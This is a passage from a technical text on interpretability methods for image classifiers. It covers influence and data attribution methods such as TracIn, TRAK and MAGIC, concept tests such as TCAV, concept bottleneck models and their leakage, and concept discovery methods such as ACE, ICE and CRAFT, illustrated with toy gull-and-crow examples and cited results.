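These approximations work well in small networks. For one with 2,616 weights, Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted and actual changes in loss. But *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that the estimates were often wrong in ResNet-50, a common deep network, and highly imprecise on ImageNet. They also varied with the network's depth and width, the training settings and the test image. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, consider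 the cause still unclear. One source of instability is that a small change to the test image alters $\nabla L(z')$ and can shift all the scores. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) shows for a simple network that this instability increases with the number of input values.

### Cheaper estimates: TracIn and TRAK

TracIn avoids the Hessian by following the training process. A training step on image $z$ with step size $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$, which lowers the test loss by about $\eta\,\nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(z')$. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, add up these amounts over a few checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training:

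$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_i \eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z',\theta_i)$$

If the sum covered the exact change at every step, the scores of all the training images would add up to the total fall in the test loss, much as integrated gradients add up to the change in a class score. Using only a few checkpoints loses that guarantee, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that it may make the estimates less accurate. Using the final network alone can also give noisy scores, because gradients are tiny once training has converged.

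TracIn also differs from influence functions when the training data contain two copies of an image. It gives credit to both, whereas an influence function gives little to either because deleting one copy changes almost nothing. This matters for shortcuts because a network usually learns them from hundreds of images, and removing any one leaves the rest. Someone checking for a shortcut can add up the influence of the whole group, but Basu, You and Feizi (2019) warn in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that this estimate can be inaccurate, since removing many images changes the weights more than removing one.

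TRAK keeps a stand-in for the Hessian but makes it small. It approximates the network near its final weights by a linear model whose inputs are gradients, and uses a random projection to shorten each gradient to a few thousand numbers. The influence of training image $i$ is then

$$\tau_i(z') = \phi(z')^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the image's shortened gradient, $\Phi$ is the table of all these gradients, and $p_i$ is the probability the network assigns to the image's correct class. The matrix $(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}$ replaces the inverse Hessian. TRAK averages the result over several networks, each trained on a random subset of the data, and sets the smallest scores to zero.

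To test such estimates, Park and colleagues retrained networks on many random subsets of the training data and calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, which they call the linear datamodeling score. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, TRAK scored 0.33 with checkpoints from five training runs and 0.36 with 100 separate networks. They also compared several methods with reference scores fitted to a very large number of retrained networks. TRAK's correlation with these scores was 0.26, compared with 0.03 for influence functions and 0.00 for TracIn.

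### Exact influence, at a price

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the influence function exactly by differentiating backwards through every step of training. Its predictions of the effect of removing a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images correlated at 0.96 with the results of retraining, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier methods.

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the images, so the same data can produce different networks. Earlier methods predict how a newly trained network would behave on average, whereas MAGIC fixes the random choices and predicts how one particular network would have behaved with different training data. This requires full control of the original training run. The training must also be smooth, meaning that small changes in how much an image counts have roughly proportional effects, and many standard training routines don't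 meet this condition.

| Method | What the checker needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | The final network and the training data | Approximating the inverse Hessian |
| TracIn | Checkpoints from training | One gradient per image and checkpoint |
| TRAK | Several networks, or checkpoints from a few runs | Training the networks, then one gradient per image and network |
| MAGIC | An exact, smooth rerun of training | 3 to 5 times the cost of training, per test image |

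MAGIC is fast enough for explaining one error in a small network, taking about 15 minutes on one graphics processor in the CIFAR-10 experiment, but its running time is still a problem for a whole test set. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by measuring combinations of test images in a single backward pass through training. For 500 CIFAR-10 test images, exact influence, which takes 500 passes, scored 0.91 with 1% of the training data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. The 1% score fell to 0.45 with 100 passes and 0.34 with 50.

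Researchers are also still developing methods that need less computation. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) improved both TracIn and TRAK by learning how much weight to give different parts of the network, in tests on a convolutional network and a vision transformer, each trained on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) proposes a method that needs only two forward passes per test image.

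### The sheep without a red square

A list of influential images doesn't show which part of each image mattered. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, add that information by making a relevance map of the influence score instead of the class score. Their score is the cosine similarity between the loss gradients of the two images, and the map is its gradient with respect to the pixels $x$ of the *training* image:

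$$M = \nabla_x \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z'),\,\nabla_\theta L(x,y)\big)$$

They smooth the map with SmoothGrad.

To test this on a shortcut, they put a red square in the bottom right corner of training images of sheep but not of cows, then fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 network to separate the two animals. The validation and test images had no squares, and the network often classified the sheep in them as cows.

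Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the sheep in a misclassified test image, which gave no hint of the cause. The most influential training images showed sheep with the red square. On the top-ranked one, the influence map highlighted the square rather than the sheep.

A toy example shows how a classifier that relies on a shortcut can make an error when the shortcut is missing. Suppose the sheep score is 1 × "sheep-like body" + 3 × "red square", and the cow score is always 2.

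| Photograph | From the body | From the square | Sheep score | Cow score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sheep with a square | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | Sheep |
| Test sheep without a square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Cow |

The trained network depends on the square for 3 points, so the body alone isn't enough. A map that divides up the test image's sheep score assigns the whole 1 point to the animal and nothing to the empty corner. The map for "cow" is blank because that score is a constant. Both maps are correct, but the cause of the error isn't in the image. In the toy network, the plain gradient would highlight the corner, since adding red there would raise the sheep score. But in a real network, the filter for the square may have zero output and zero gradient until the square is clearly visible.

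The classifier that detects chest drains instead of collapsed lungs can fail in the same way. An untreated patient has no drain for a relevance map to highlight, so the evidence of the error is in the training X-rays of patients who had drains.

Bacha and George's result is convincing as a demonstration, but they give no error rate and illustrate the missing square with only one test image. In their larger test, the shortcut was a coloured patch that was present rather than missing. They added it to between 0% and 100% of the dog images in a subset of CIFAR-10, then to test images of ships. As the patch became more common in training, the networks classified more of these ships as dogs, and a larger share of the strongest influence fell on the patch. Part of the increase in that share may only reflect that more training images had a patch to highlight. As with ordinary relevance maps, a control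 with patches on every class would strengthen the evidence.

They did check the maps in another way, by keeping only the most influential 20% of a training image's pixels, training the network on the result for one more step, and measuring the loss on the test image. The loss fell by 0.078 on average, whereas keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. This is evidence that the maps identify influential pixels, though one extra step is much less than a full training run.

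### Finding wrong labels and contaminated images

Influence can also help find wrong labels without a test image. Self-influence is the influence of a training image on its own loss. TracIn computes it by multiplying the squared length of each of the image's gradients by the step size and adding up the results. Mislabelled images tend to score high because the network has to fit them against the evidence from similar images.

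Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the CIFAR-10 training labels to the most plausible wrong class, then ranked all 50,000 images by self-influence. The top 10,000 images contained more than 4,000 of the 5,000 wrong labels, while a random 10,000 would contain about 1,000. When the images were ranked using influence functions instead, the top 10,000 contained less than half of the wrong labels.

This ranking can change from one trained network to the next. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) repeated the test on small datasets with 50 networks sampled from the same set-up, and the share of wrong labels found varied widely. Ranking images by training loss is simpler and makes a useful baseline. Koh and Liang found more wrong labels with influence than with loss, but they tested on spam emails rather than images.

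Relevance maps are little help in tracing a prediction to mislabelled training images. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) describes a classifier of birds and dogs trained with 10% of its labels swapped. The classifier's maps of the mislabelled images looked much like those from a network trained on the correct labels, with similarity scores between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical.

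For a particular error, the most harmful training images are often more informative than the most helpful ones. When a network misclassified a sheep as a dog, Bacha and George found that the two most harmful images were one of a Dalmatian and one of both a dog and a sheep. The influence map of the second image highlighted the dog. An image with two animals but only one label could plausibly contribute to this kind of error, and the map shows which animal to crop or relabel.

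Training images that support the correct label can reveal gaps in the training data. Garima and colleagues examined an image of a microphone that a network had classified as a Band-Aid. The training images that most supported the correct label showed microphones of a different style, which suggests adding more images of microphones like the one in the test image.

### When the influential images look right

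The most influential images usually belong to the class the user expects. Park and colleagues found that the vast majority of helpful images had the same class as the test image, and Garima and colleagues found much the same on ImageNet. The list can therefore reassure users even when the classifier is faulty. If the classifier correctly labels a sheep with a red square, the top-ranked images will probably be other sheep with red squares, and a user who checks only the animals will find nothing wrong. In the bird study with nearest neighbours, people accepted most wrong predictions when all the reference images came from the predicted class. A list of influential images looks the same to the user, so it could well have a similar effect.

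The label chosen for the test image affects which training images are listed. With two classes, switching the label from "sheep" to "cow" reverses the test image's loss gradient, so the most helpful training images for one label become the most harmful for the other. Looking at both ends of the ranking therefore shows the training images that favor each label.

A red square is easy to notice once the right image is on the screen, but a slight tint or a compression trace is harder to spot, and contamination can be invisible. For each test image, Koh and Liang chose one of the 1,800 training images of a dog-and-fish classifier, changed it imperceptibly, and retrained the classifier's last layer. This reversed the prediction for 335 of 591 test images. Even if the ranking put the altered image first, the user would see an ordinary picture.

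Bacha and George also tried influence functions, but these often returned odd-looking images with a high loss, while gradient cosine returned images that resembled the input. Cosine similarity ignores the Hessian and the lengths of the gradients, which stops a few high-loss images from dominating every list, but some of those images may be the label errors that the checker needs to find. Resemblance to the input also isn't evidence of influence. In the comparison by Park and colleagues, a related method based on gradient similarity had a correlation of only 0.03 with the reference scores. Removing the top-ranked images and retraining is a better test of a method than judging whether its results look sensible. The change in the prediction can then be compared with the change after removing the same number of random images from the same class.

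## Testing a concept that has been named in advance

A viewer given a relevance map, a row of neighbours or a list of influential images still has to guess which property mattered. A concept test checks such a guess by measuring whether more of the property would raise the class score. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced the best-known procedure, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). It works on a classifier already in use and doesn't need concept labels in the training data.

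### From example images to a TCAV score

1. Collect images that show the concept and a set of random images for comparison. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures from a search engine.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the values $h$ in one layer.
3. Fit a linear separator, a flat boundary with the concept images on one side and the random images on the other. The direction perpendicular to the boundary, scaled to length 1, is the concept vector $v$.
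4. Take images of the class in question. For each one, compute the directional derivative, which is the rate at which the class score changes as the layer's values move along $v$:

$$D_v(x) = \nabla_h s_c(x)\cdot v$$

5. Report the share of these images for which the derivative is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of class images with } D_v(x) > 0}{\text{number of class images}}$$

Even a meaningless set of images produces a vector, so the score needs a baseline. Kim and colleagues refit the separator, typically 500 times, with different random images each time, and keep the concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. Meaningless vectors should average 0.5, because swapping two random sets of images reverses the direction between them. In their tests on zebras, this step removed a misleadingly high score for "dotted" and kept "striped".

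However, the concept images stay the same in all 500 runs, so a chance peculiarity of those images can also give consistent scores. A stricter control is to run the whole procedure with several sets of random images in place of the concept images and see what scores they get.

The result also depends on which layer is tested. Kim and colleagues could separate colours accurately at every depth of the network, but people and objects became easy to separate only in later layers.

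### Why "blue" and "body" both score 1.0

Suppose the layer is the toy network's embedding and the separators are perfect, so that each concept vector points along one feature. The gull score is 2 × "gull-like body" + 4 × "blue".

| Concept | Concept vector (body, blue) | Derivative of the gull score | TCAV for "gull" | Contribution in the crow photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | (0, 1) | 4 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
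| Gull-like body | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Blue and the bird's body both get the highest possible TCAV score because TCAV measures how often a concept raises the gull score, not by how much. A checker who saw only the TCAV scores would learn that blue raises the gull score, which is useful, but would also think that the bird's body matters just as much.

On the embedding, the score can't take any value between 0 and 1. The class score there is a weighted sum, so its gradient is the list of weights $w_c$ for every image and the derivative is always

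$$D_v(x) = w_c\cdot v$$

If $w_c\cdot v$ is positive, every image counts towards the score and TCAV is 1. Otherwise TCAV is 0. Testing more images of the class doesn't change the result, and only averaging over several concept vectors can give an intermediate value. For this layer it makes more sense to report $w_c\cdot v$ itself, and also to multiply it by how much the concept varies between images. The gull over the sea and the crow on grass differ by 0.75 in "blue" and 0.4 in "body", so blue accounts for 3.0 of the difference in their gull scores and body for 0.8.

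In earlier layers the derivative varies from image to image, but TCAV still ignores its size. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visual-TCAV* that "grass" and "dimples" could get identical scores for the class "golf ball" even if one contributes far more. They also found nearly equal TCAV scores in networks that relied on a planted tag to different degrees.

Their alternative keeps the sizes. It computes integrated gradients for the feature maps, weights each map by how strongly it responds to the concept, and counts only the cells where the concept appears. Without its rescaling steps, the method would give 3.0 for blue and 0.2 for the body in the crow photograph. Unlike TCAV, it also works on single images. When a network misclassified an ox as a Dalmatian, the method attributed more than half of the "Dalmatian" score to the concept "spotted". For networks with more than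 two classes, it leaves out negative contributions, so it can't show that a concept counted against a class.

### Accurate separators that miss the concept

The table above assumed perfect concept vectors. Suppose instead that the checker wants a vector for "gull-like body" and has one picture with the concept, the gull over the sea at (0.5, 0.75), and one without it, the crow on grass at (0.1, 0). The separator's direction is the difference between them:

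$$v = \frac{(0.4,\;0.75)}{0.85} \approx (0.47,\;0.88), \qquad w_{\text{gull}}\cdot v \approx 2\times 0.47 + 4\times 0.88 \approx 4.5$$

The "body" vector now consists mostly of blue. Its derivative is even larger than that of blue alone, so the checker would conclude that the network relies heavily on the bird. Repeating the fit with other random images wouldn't help as long as every gull is pictured over the sea, because every vector would lean towards blue.

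The separator's accuracy does not reveal this problem either. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed this in *Probing the Probes* for 148 kinds of object. For each object, they fitted a separator in a late layer of ResNet-50, using 50 images with the object and 50 without it. On average, the separators classified 81% of test images correctly. They then collected images without the object that the separator had wrongly accepted, and trained a second separator to tell these from other images without the object. Although none of its training images contained the object, the second separator still classified 74% of the original test images correctly. The two vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

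Some of that 74% may be legitimate. A cow wrongly accepted as a horse has more in common with a horse than the pasture it stands in, so the second separator could learn real features of the concept. For a more direct test, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cut out the objects and pasted them onto random backgrounds. They tested several ways of fitting the separator, and guessing would score 50%.

| How the separator was fitted | Ordinary test images | Random backgrounds |
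|---|---|---|
| Standard, with separate weights for every position | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Standard, with feature maps summed over positions | 84.8% | 57.1% |
| To match outlines of the object, summed over positions | 72.8% | 60.7% |
| Average of the standard and outline vectors, summed over positions | 84.8% | 58.6% |

The standard separators' accuracy fell nearly to chance. Pasted pictures look unnatural, and some of the objects filled as little as 1% of the original image, so even a good separator would probably lose some accuracy, but the order of the methods is still informative. Summing over positions requires no extra work and helps in both columns, because it leaves far fewer weights to fit. Outlines help more with random backgrounds, but someone has to mark the objects, and outlines don't suit concepts without a location, such as a grey tint.

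A map of the concept helps to find out what a particular vector responds to. With feature maps $A_k$, a separator with weights $v_k$ and constant $b$, and $N$ cells, the value in cell $u$ is

$$\phi(u) = \frac{b}{N} + \sum_k v_k A_k(u)$$

This is a class activation map with the concept vector in place of the class weights, and its values add up to the separator's output. For "car", the maps of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues highlighted wheels and road. For "building", they often highlighted an upper corner of the picture, possibly because it showed sky. Looking at the images that scored highest on a vector was less effective at finding such problems. It was still informative for Kim and colleagues, who sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO" and found that pinstripes ranked highest.

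### The choice of concept images

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues gave an earlier warning in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023). They explained one scene classifier twice, once with labelled photographs from ADE20k and once with labelled photographs from Pascal. For 32 concepts that appear in both collections, they fitted one vector per collection. The vectors detected the concepts well on each collection, with mean AUCs of 92% and 88%, but the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was below 0.1. It was 0.006 for "bag" and slightly negative for "rock".

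A low similarity doesn't prove that either vector is wrong, because many different boundaries can separate the same images in a layer with hundreds of values. But the explanations also changed with the collection. With a simpler method that fits the classifier's predictions to the concept labels, the explanation for "hockey arena" was grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard in one collection, and plaything and road in the other. Some differences between the collections are large. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

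Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend concept images that resemble the classifier's training data. This is sensible for camera, resolution and style, but matching the backgrounds too would copy the shortcut into the concept vector. If gulls in the training data are always over the sea, gulls chosen to match will be over the sea too. For the toy network, the checker needs images of gulls over the sea and gulls on grass, compared with crows in the sky and crows on grass. The average difference between the groups is then (0.4, 0), and the derivative along that direction is 2, which is the correct value.

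Balanced photographs like these may not exist, so Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, made them by pasting objects onto ten types of scene. They used seven networks and more than 50 concepts, with separators that classify each cell of a feature map as part of the object or not. In the resulting images, they measured the overlap between the predicted and true outlines as the area inside both divided by the area inside either.

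For "cat", the overlap was 8% higher on indoor scenes than on arbitrary backgrounds, while for "cow" it was 19% lower. Both animals should be recognisable in a kitchen, so the vectors had probably encoded the places where each usually appears. Other results are harder to interpret. Nearly every concept did worse against machinery, but those backgrounds may simply be cluttered. The pasted indoor scenes often contain chairs, which makes the test for "chair" unreliable. On roads, the overlap for the red fox fell by only 1% to 2%, although Schwalbe and colleagues stress the danger of missing animals there.

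To reduce the bias, the researchers also fit the vectors on pasted images. One new background per object was enough to improve the overlap on random backgrounds, with little or no loss on the original photographs. If the bias disappears after this, it came from the concept images, but if it remains, the network itself may represent the object differently in different places. Schwalbe and colleagues didn't test how much these biases affect class predictions.

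### Classifiers that predict concepts first

A concept bottleneck model doesn't need a separator after training, because it predicts the concepts as an intermediate step. One part of the network, $g$, turns the image into a score for each concept on a fixed list, and a second part, $f$, computes the class from those scores alone:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) compares three ways to train a model with two parts, $g$, which predicts concepts from the image, and $f$, which predicts the class from those concepts. Independent training trains $f$ on the true concept labels. Sequential training trains $g$ first, then trains $f$ on its predictions. Joint training adjusts both at once to reduce a weighted sum of the class error and the concept errors. On photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, such as wing colour,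 an ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of the test images, compared with 19.9% for joint training and 24.0% for independent training. On knee X-rays with ten clinical concepts, the jointly trained bottleneck was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network.

The concept scores were wrong for 3% of the bird concepts, while linear separators fitted to the ordinary network were wrong for 9%. Some concepts that a checker wants to test may therefore be hard to find in a network that was not trained to predict them.

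The main benefit for users is that they can correct a concept's value and see whether the predicted class changes. Suppose a small bottleneck model computes a gull score of 4 × "white feathers", while the crow score is always 2. For a crow photographed against a bright sky, the model predicts 0.8 for "white feathers", so the gull score is 3.2 and the model classifies the bird as a gull. If a user corrects the value to 0, the gull score falls to 0 and the model classifies the bird as a crow.

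| "White feathers" | Gull score | Crow score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (predicted) | 3.2 | 2 | Gull |
| 0 (corrected) | 0 | 2 | Crow |

The correction fixes the prediction, so the error was in recognising the feathers. If correcting every concept had not fixed the prediction, the error would have been in the step from concepts to class, or the list would have lacked a concept that separates the two birds. For the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues found that correcting two concepts reduced the typical error in the severity grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

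A network can score a concept correctly without detecting it in the image. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher removed the bill from a photograph of a bird, and a network trained on the same bird data still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. It still made two of the three predictions after the whole head was removed. This is more likely because Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept labels, so a network can recognise the species from other parts of the image and then predict the bill from the species.

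To find such cases without editing pictures, Heidemann and colleagues compare a network's accuracy on images where two correlated concepts are both present or both absent with its accuracy on images with only one. A large gap suggests that the network uses one concept as a stand-in for the other. In one example, a network was trained on computer-generated scenes where a torus and a faceted ball always appeared together. On test images where the shapes were uncorrelated, it recognised the torus in 99.5% and the faceted ball in 43.1%.

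Giving more weight in training to images with only one of the two concepts helped. At a correlation of 0.94, it raised accuracy for the faceted ball from 71.9% to 80.6%. However, it requires some such images, and real data may have few or none.

### Information that leaks through the concept scores

A concept score can take many values, so it can encode more than whether the concept is present. Suppose every bird in a collection has a long beak, and the network gives "long beak" a score of 0.9 when the background is blue and 0.8 when it isn't. Both scores count as correct, but $f$ can compute 40 × (score − 0.85), which adds 2 to the gull score when the background is blue and subtracts 2 when it isn't. The classifier can therefore still use the background as a shortcut, through the "long beak" score in the bottleneck.

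Leakage also spoils corrections. If a user sets "long beak" to its true value of 1, the formula adds 6 to the gull score regardless of the background, because $f$ learned to respond to differences of 0.1.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage with mutual information, $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. A concept score $\hat C_i$ leaks information about the class $Y$ if it carries more than the true concept $C_i$ does:

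$$I(\hat C_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y)$$

In the beak example, the true concept is the same for every bird, so it carries no information about the species. If gulls and crows are equally common and only the gulls have a blue background, the score carries one bit of information about the species, which is enough to tell gulls from crows. Scores can also leak information about other concepts.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives a more realistic case, in which a model's score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which the model uses to predict "male". The paper also describes a practical check, which is to predict the class using only concepts that should be irrelevant to it, once with the true labels and once with the model's scores. If the predictions are better with the scores, the scores are leaking extra information. Makonnen,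 Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate this information directly, but they tested their measure mainly on synthetic data, and its stability depended on the classifier used for the estimate.

A low leakage figure can mislead if the model can predict the class without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on a scale where 0 means no leakage about the class. The ordinary bottleneck scored 0.05, and two designs that were more flexible scored about 0.1. The fourth scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts.

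A very long list of concepts can also make the bottleneck useless. Let $\varphi$ be the embedding, $W$ the weights of an ordinary classifier and $W_C$ the weights that turn the embedding into concept scores. If there are at least as many concepts as numbers in the embedding, and $W_C$ loses no information, then choosing

$$W_F = W\,(W_C^{\top}W_C)^{-1}W_C^{\top} \quad\text{gives}\quad W_F W_C\,\varphi = W\varphi$$

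The class scores are exactly those of the ordinary classifier, even if $W_C$ is random and the concept names mean nothing. For the chest X-ray classifier with 1,024 numbers in its embedding, 1,024 random "concepts" would reproduce the scores. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to earlier work and addresses it by letting only the few strongest concepts contribute to each prediction.

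Another remedy is to round every concept score to 0 or 1 before computing the class, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as a hard bottleneck. In the beak example, both scores become 1 and no longer carry information about the background. Rounding lowers accuracy, though, and *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that hard bottlenecks also improved slowly when users corrected only a few concepts. Its own models, which are penalized in training for extra information in the scores, improved steadily with each group of corrected concepts. Independent training is another option, since it keeps leaked information out of $f$'s training. Part of the accuracy joint training gained on the birds may well have come from leakage.

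None of these remedies ensures that a concept score depends on the right part of the image. *SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a bottleneck that makes a map for each concept as part of its prediction. On a set of photographs with marked attributes, its maps overlapped the marked regions by 16% on average, about the same as Grad-CAM maps of an earlier bottleneck (17%). Its maps scored higher, 45% against 39%, on a measure that penalises only relevance outside the marked region.

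### Errors that concept tests expose

Concept tests are most useful for shortcuts that a relevance map can't separate from the object, such as colour and texture. In the photograph with a blue tint, the map added together the evidence from the colour and the evidence from the body, which a concept test would keep separate.

A tint is also one of the easiest concepts to define well, because the checker can add it to any picture. The clear crow photograph has the embedding (0.1, 0.75) and the tinted one (0.1, 1), so the difference points only along "blue". Pairing a picture with an altered copy should also work for blur, brightness or JPEG compression, and it avoids most of the trouble with backgrounds.

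Kim and colleagues found that two widely used networks relied on "red" for fire engines and "striped" for zebras. This is reasonable up to a point, but a network that needs only a texture to pick a class can mislabel an image, as with the ox labelled as a Dalmatian. They also found that "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", a link to a social group that would be hard to see in a relevance map of an apron.

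The tests can also help people find a specific correction when a network confuses two classes. Kim and colleagues examined a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina and often graded mild cases as moderate. A type of aneurysm more typical of moderate disease had a relatively high TCAV score for the mild grade. A doctor who saw this wanted the network to give the aneurysms less weight for mild cases.

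These tests depend on someone thinking of the right concept. A checker might test the toy network for "gull-like body", "beak" and "wings", get plausible answers, and never try "blue". Those answers would not show that most of the gull score came from a concept missing from the list. A longer list helps only to a point. In a study with 125 participants, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people recognised 72% of the relevant concepts in an image when the explanation used 8 concepts and 57% when it used 32, and most participants wanted no more than 32. Some methods discover concepts without a list, but someone still has to work out what those concepts are.

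## Finding concepts that nobody has named in advance

Discovery methods find components first and name them afterwards, whereas a concept test starts with a named concept. They split the network's internal values into a small number of recurring components. Each component is a direction in the network's representation, like a concept vector, but it comes from the classifier's own values rather than from pictures chosen to show a concept. The software displays the images or image parts that express each component most strongly, and a person or a vision-language model suggests a name. A separate calculation estimates how much the component matters for a class. These methods can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, such as a colour or texture, if one of the components captures it.

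### Clustering pieces of images

The simplest way to find concepts is to cut up the images and group the pieces. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which does this for one class at a time, using about 50 images. ACE divides each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so the pieces range from patches of texture to whole objects. It then enlarges every segment to the network's normal input size, runs it through the network and clusters the segments by their values in a late layer. Each cluster is a candidate concept, and ACE ranks the candidates by TCAV score.

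In an ImageNet classifier, the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked. A concept can be common without being important, though. Nearly every picture of a police van contains asphalt, but the classifier relied on the "Police" lettering instead.

To keep its clusters coherent, ACE discards segments that don't fit, including those that appear in very few images. It would probably discard a copyright tag that appeared in only two of the 50 pictures. ACE also assigns each segment to only one cluster, so a patch of blue feathers can count as "blue" or as "feathers" but not both.

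### Factorizing the feature maps

Non-negative matrix factorization lets one place in an image contain several components. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, apply it to the last feature maps and call the method ICE. Every cell of every image becomes a row in a table $V$, which ICE approximates as

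$$V = SP + U, \qquad S \ge 0,\; P \ge 0$$

Each row of $P$ is a component, $S$ records how much of each component a cell contains, and $U$ is the remainder. Components can only add up and never cancel, which tends to produce recognisable parts. In a network that averages its feature maps, the class score divides in the same way:

$$s_c = b_c + \bar{S}\,P\,w_c + \bar{U}\,w_c$$

The bars denote averages over the cells of one image. $Pw_c$ lists the weight of each component, and the last term is the part of the score that the explanation leaves out.

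In the toy photograph of a gull over the sea, the bird's cell has the values (2, 0) for body and blue, and each sea cell has (0, 1). Two components, (1, 0) and (0, 1), reproduce these cells exactly. They divide the gull score of 4.0 into 1.0 for the body and 3.0 for blue. The cells that express the blue component show only empty sea.

This no longer works reliably if every photograph has a blue tint, because the bird's cell becomes (2, 1) and two different pairs of components then fit perfectly.

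| Components | Contribution of the bird component | Contribution of blue | Gull score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| (2, 1) and (0, 1) | 2 | 3 | 5 |

In the lower row, the component that looks like "bird" is half bird and half tint, and the checker can't tell this from the fit. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) note in *CRAFT* that such factorizations generally have more than one solution. Adding a few untinted photographs resolves the ambiguity here, because non-negative amounts of (2, 1) and (0, 1) can't produce an untinted bird's cell of (2, 0). It therefore helps to include images in which one property appears without the other.

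Zhang and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the components. Participants saw a highlighted region and chose which of five components it expressed, so guessing would score 20%. For one ImageNet network, they were right 74% of the time with non-negative factorization, 66% with clustering and 38% with principal component analysis, a factorization that allows negative values. For another network, the figures were 63%, 45% and 40%. Principal component analysis reproduced the networks' predictions best, but its components were the hardest to recognise. Participants who saw its components were about as confident as the others.

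### Splitting mixed components and ranking them

CRAFT factorizes the values of random image crops instead of single cells. If each row of $A$ holds the embedding of one crop, it solves

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - UW^{\top}\rVert^2$$

where the columns of $W$ are the components and $U$ gives their amounts. The crops come from every image that the classifier assigned to the class, including its mistakes. Using only correct predictions could hide exactly the faults a checker is looking for.

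Late layers tend to merge different properties of a class. When a component looks like a mixture, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that express it most and factorizes their values again in an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues tested this by asking people to spot a crop that came from a different component. People without a background in computer vision succeeded 61% of the time with the original components and 67% with those from the earlier layer. The gain is real but modest, and the method requires someone to notice first that a component is mixed.

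To rank components, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each one by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1 and records how the class score $Y$ varies. The importance of component $i$ is its total Sobol index:

$$S_i = \frac{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

$M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the other random numbers, held fixed. If the score is a sum of contributions $c_i M_i$, the index reduces to $c_i^2/\sum_j c_j^2$, because every $M_i$ has the same variance. In the crow photograph, where blue contributes 3.0 and the body 0.2, blue gets 99.6% and the body 0.4%, whereas TCAV gave both a score of 1.0. But squaring removes the sign, so a component that lowered the gull score by 3.0 would rank just as high, and the checker should look up its direction separately.

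CRAFT can also map where each component appears. When a ResNet-50 network labelled a picture of an astronaut on the moon as a "shovel", an ordinary relevance map didn't explain why. CRAFT found two main components, which Fel and colleagues named "dirt" and "ski pants". People clearing snow often wear ski pants in the training pictures of shovels.

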